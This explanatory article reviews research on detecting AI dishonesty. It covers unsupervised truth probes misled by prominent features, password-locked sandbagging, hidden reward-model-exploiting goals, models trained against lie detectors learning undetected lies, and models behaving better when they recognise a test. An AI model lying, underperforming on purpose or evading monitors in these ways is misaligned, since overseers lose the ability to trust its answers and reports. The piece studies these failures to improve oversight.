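Some tasks included features that stand out more than truth. In one, the model had to pick the correct solution from two attempts at a school maths problem. The team added an irrelevant feature to one attempt, chosen at random: the prompt mentioned that a professor had given that answer, or the attempt had extra punctuation or used a different tense. Two further tasks used real text with two competing features, and the prompt specified which feature the model should judge.

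| Task | Competing feature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct maths solution | A professor's opinion | Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy |
| Correct maths solution | Extra punctuation | Most stayed within 5 points |
| Correct maths solution | Past or future tense | Most stayed within 2 points |
| Factual accuracy of political statements | Left-wing or right-wing content | All but the PCA ensembles followed political leaning more than accuracy |
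| Sexual explicitness of online comments | Toxicity | All but the self-labelled examples followed toxicity about as much, or more |

When the prompt asked about political leaning instead of accuracy, every method worked as intended. The methods mostly found whichever feature was more prominent to the model, and the question had little effect. The result with the professor is the most worrying for code review, because a model can predict an engineer's approval even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

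The cluster-based correction designed for CCS did not noticeably help with the professor's opinion.

**Unbalanced training sets.** Most code that people submit for review probably works, so a large unlabelled collection would contain few broken functions. To imitate this, the team used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which secretly downloaded and ran malicious software. They trained each method on sets in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe, then tested whether it ranked safe sequences above malicious ones.

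When 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard detector, which does not use the unbalanced set, scored above 0.75. It reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter model, where 0.75 was possible with a balanced set. Some of the success may come from detecting an accidental difference in authorship, since a weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones.

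On maths, CCS and the PCA detector got clearly worse when every solution in the training set was correct. The team expected this, because subtracting the average activity then removes information about truth as well as about the final word. The same reasoning applies when every solution is wrong, but the detectors then did as well as they had with a balanced set, or better.

**Questions without an answer.** The team mixed maths solutions with political claims such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give extreme scores to the maths solutions and middling scores to the political claims. To measure this, they compared how widely the two kinds of score spread:

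relative confidence = ½ × variance of the maths scores / variance of all scores, mixed equally

A method that gives +3 to correct maths solutions, −3 to wrong ones and 0 to every political claim has a relative confidence of 100%. If it instead gives +3 to half the political claims and −3 to the rest, its relative confidence is 50%. Some methods ranked the maths solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but none had a relative confidence of 60% or more, which means their scores were nearly as confident on political claims, such as those about gun rights, as on maths.

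Techniques that select a model's labels by a confidence threshold would keep many responses to questions that have no answer.

### How far combining methods helped

Canavan and colleagues hoped that if the most prominent feature was the wrong one, another detector might still find truth. They built ensembles of 128 or 256 detectors, using either random detectors or the leading directions from PCA. In one version, they added detectors one at a time and reversed any that disagreed with the existing members on at least half the examples. This needs no labels, but it favours whatever feature most detectors share.

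The other version weighted each detector by its AUROC on the easy labelled statements. A detector with an AUROC of 0.9 counted about 20 times as much as one with 0.6. The team also tried training a single detector on the CCS loss and the easy labels together. The aim was to use the unlabelled hard data to find which ideas are prominent in the model, and the easy labels to exclude the irrelevant ones.

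The clearest success was on political statements, where the PCA ensembles were the only methods that didn't follow political leaning more than accuracy. But no ensemble or mixture scored above 0.75 on malicious commands when nearly all the training sequences were safe, or reached 60% relative confidence on the mixture of maths and politics. On malicious commands, the easy-to-hard detector alone did better than any of the combinations meant to improve on it. Developers who didn't know in advance which problem they faced would have no good way to choose among these methods.

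The results are better evidence of how these methods can fail than of how often they would fail on current frontier models. An immediate true-or-false judgement uses only what a small model can work out in one step. A model that reasons in writing could check the arithmetic and notice that the professor was wrong. The rise from 0.67 to 0.87 between the two Llama models also suggests that size matters. But reasoning also gives a model more room to work out what a labeller would accept, and a larger model understands labellers better.

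The team did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods either, so the stronger results for Internal Coherence Maximization, which came from fine-tuned models, still need testing under these conditions. Their warning about silent failure applies to models of any size. Where nobody has the true answers, a method that tracks political leaning instead of truth still produces confident labels, and nothing in its output reveals the mistake.

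### Anthropic's five test cases

Wang and colleagues compared honesty techniques on much larger models, using versions of Claude, mostly Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They counted a statement as a lie only if they had evidence that the model believed otherwise, which they usually got by asking the same question without whatever had prompted the lie. To imitate questions nobody can check, they let the techniques use general examples of honesty but no labels from the tasks themselves.

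| Test case | What the model lies about | Result of the best techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play under pressure | Facts it knows, when its instructions give it a motive to lie | Close to or above 80% honest |
| Suspicious user | Multiple-choice answers, when the user seems to intend harm | Close to or above 80% honest |
| Secret instruction | An encrypted instruction it is following | Close to or above 80% honest |
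| Password | Maths it can do when the prompt contains a password | 58% of the unlocked model's performance |
| Hidden goal | A learned habit of exploiting reward models | 36% honest with further training, 10% with prompts |

The most effective training used prompts that encouraged deception, paired with honest replies. In one example, a car-repair assistant had instructions to play down serious faults. When the user asked whether it had any deceptive goals, it admitted that it did. Training on such examples raised the average honesty rate across the five cases from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that asked for honesty raised it to 65%. Training on ordinary code, instructions or web text had much less effect, so the gain did not come from the models simply losing the ability to lie.

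The password case is closest to the engineer's situation. The team trained the model to imitate the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku on maths problems, except when the prompt contained the password. In effect, a strong model learned to reproduce a weak labeller's answers, including the mistakes. General honesty training and prompts restored more than half of its ability without any correct maths labels.

It is less certain that these wrong answers were lies, because the model may have come to believe them. When it went on to discuss its own wrong solutions, it admitted the error 77% of the time, but it also called 40% of its correct solutions wrong.

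Catching lies was harder to improve. Asking a model to judge a transcript of its own answer already gave an average AUROC of 0.82, even though three of the five cases used models trained to lie or conceal something. Honesty training and prompts raised the average to 0.88. Detectors that use a model's internal activity did worse. In an earlier experiment, one such detector scored 0.96 on a Llama model. When the team repeated that experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the detector scored about 0.70 with the settings closest to the original's. Success with Alice and Bob therefore doesn't show that the same detectors would work on a commercial model.

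Sampling four answers to an honesty prompt takes far fewer resources than honesty training and did surprisingly well. In four of the five cases, at least one of the four answers was honest more often than a single answer was after honesty training. However, somebody still has to recognise which answer is honest. An auditor can follow up a confession about a hidden goal, but an engineer with the leap-year misconception would pick the wrong answer.

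The team did not test what happens when developers use these detectors or honest versions to reward a model. They also note that their models were not trained to keep up a lie across different situations. A labeller simulator might do that without planning to, since it would predict the same mistaken engineer's answers whenever the subject came up.

### What developers report about current models

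Developers publish some honesty results in system cards, which describe tests of a new model. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, released in spring 2026, reports that the model scored 95.4% on MASK, the benchmark behind the role-play test case above, matching the previous best. On questions containing a false assumption, the model was honest 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6.

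MASK tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure from the prompt, which measures honesty better than accuracy does. But Wang and colleagues included it as their easy case for detecting lies, and a labeller simulator's dishonesty comes from training rather than from pressure in the prompt, so it appears in answers to plain questions.

In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model is markedly less prone to hallucination and sycophancy than Sonnet 4.6, but also that it mentions being in a test significantly more often than earlier models did. This makes the improvements harder to interpret, because a model that recognises a test may answer more honestly there than elsewhere.

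OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company has broadly deployed, and its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, also calls it the company's most aligned. The post's evidence includes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra did so in none. The test measures whether a model stays within its limits, so it doesn't show whether the model's answers match what it knows.

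*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* (2026) argues that Astra could pass many of the published tests without being better aligned, partly because it may recognise them. OpenAI wrote in the system card, as Transformer reported, that it would probably not catch the model covertly underperforming. OpenAI (2026) also updated some of its alignment tests on September 22 and added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix, so comparisons over time need care.

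Developers can grade all of these tests, so a model could score well even if it is honest only when it predicts that someone will check.

### Signs that a technique has only hidden the gap

The most direct sign that a model's honesty doesn't extend this far is a high score on questions the labellers judge well and a low score on questions they are known to get wrong. In a hypothetical example, an audit establishes the truth about 1,000 functions and finds that the engineer had misjudged 50 of them.

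| | Honest model | Labeller simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the engineer's verdicts | 90.5% | 97.6% |
| Accuracy on all 1,000 functions | 95.0% | 93.6% |
| Accuracy where the engineer was right | 95% | 98% |
| Accuracy where the engineer was wrong | 95% | 10% |

The simulator looks better when judged by the engineer's verdicts. Even after the audit, overall accuracy differs by only 1.4 points, which developers could easily attribute to chance. Only the last row shows an obvious difference. Fifty functions are enough to distinguish 10% from 95%, but not 85% from 95%, so detecting a partial improvement would require several hundred known errors.

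Developers should count only errors on questions where the model has shown that it knows the truth, as in the password case. Otherwise a technique that only teaches the model more about calendars would appear to make it more honest. They should also set aside some kinds of error to test only after they have finished choosing and adjusting the technique. If they try twenty versions and keep the one that does best on leap years, they may have fixed only leap years. The audit covers only misconceptions that somebody has discovered.

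A second warning sign is that the model's answers become more convincing without becoming more accurate. Developers can have people rate how persuasive the model's reviews are, then compare the ratings with the audit. If ratings rise for reviews of the 50 misjudged functions while accuracy on them stays at 10%, the technique has taught the model to defend the engineer's mistakes.

Developers can also compare the model's answer with its internal activity. Suppose a detector trained on that activity for easy functions signals that the calendar function is broken, but the model approves the function. The model then contains information that its answer doesn't use. If the detector and the answer agree, that is weaker evidence of honesty, especially if developers used the same detector in training. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, some models trained against a lie detector learned to tell lies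 that it missed, so this comparison would not have exposed those lies.

Results can also change with the amount of training. In the weak-to-strong experiments, large students often became more accurate and then less accurate as they trained on flawed labels. A single test early in training could therefore overstate how well a technique works. If the model rejects 90% of the bad calendar functions after 10,000 labels but only 40% after 100,000, while its agreement with the engineer keeps rising, the technique has only delayed the effect of the labels. To detect this, developers have to save copies of the model during training and test each one on the same known errors.
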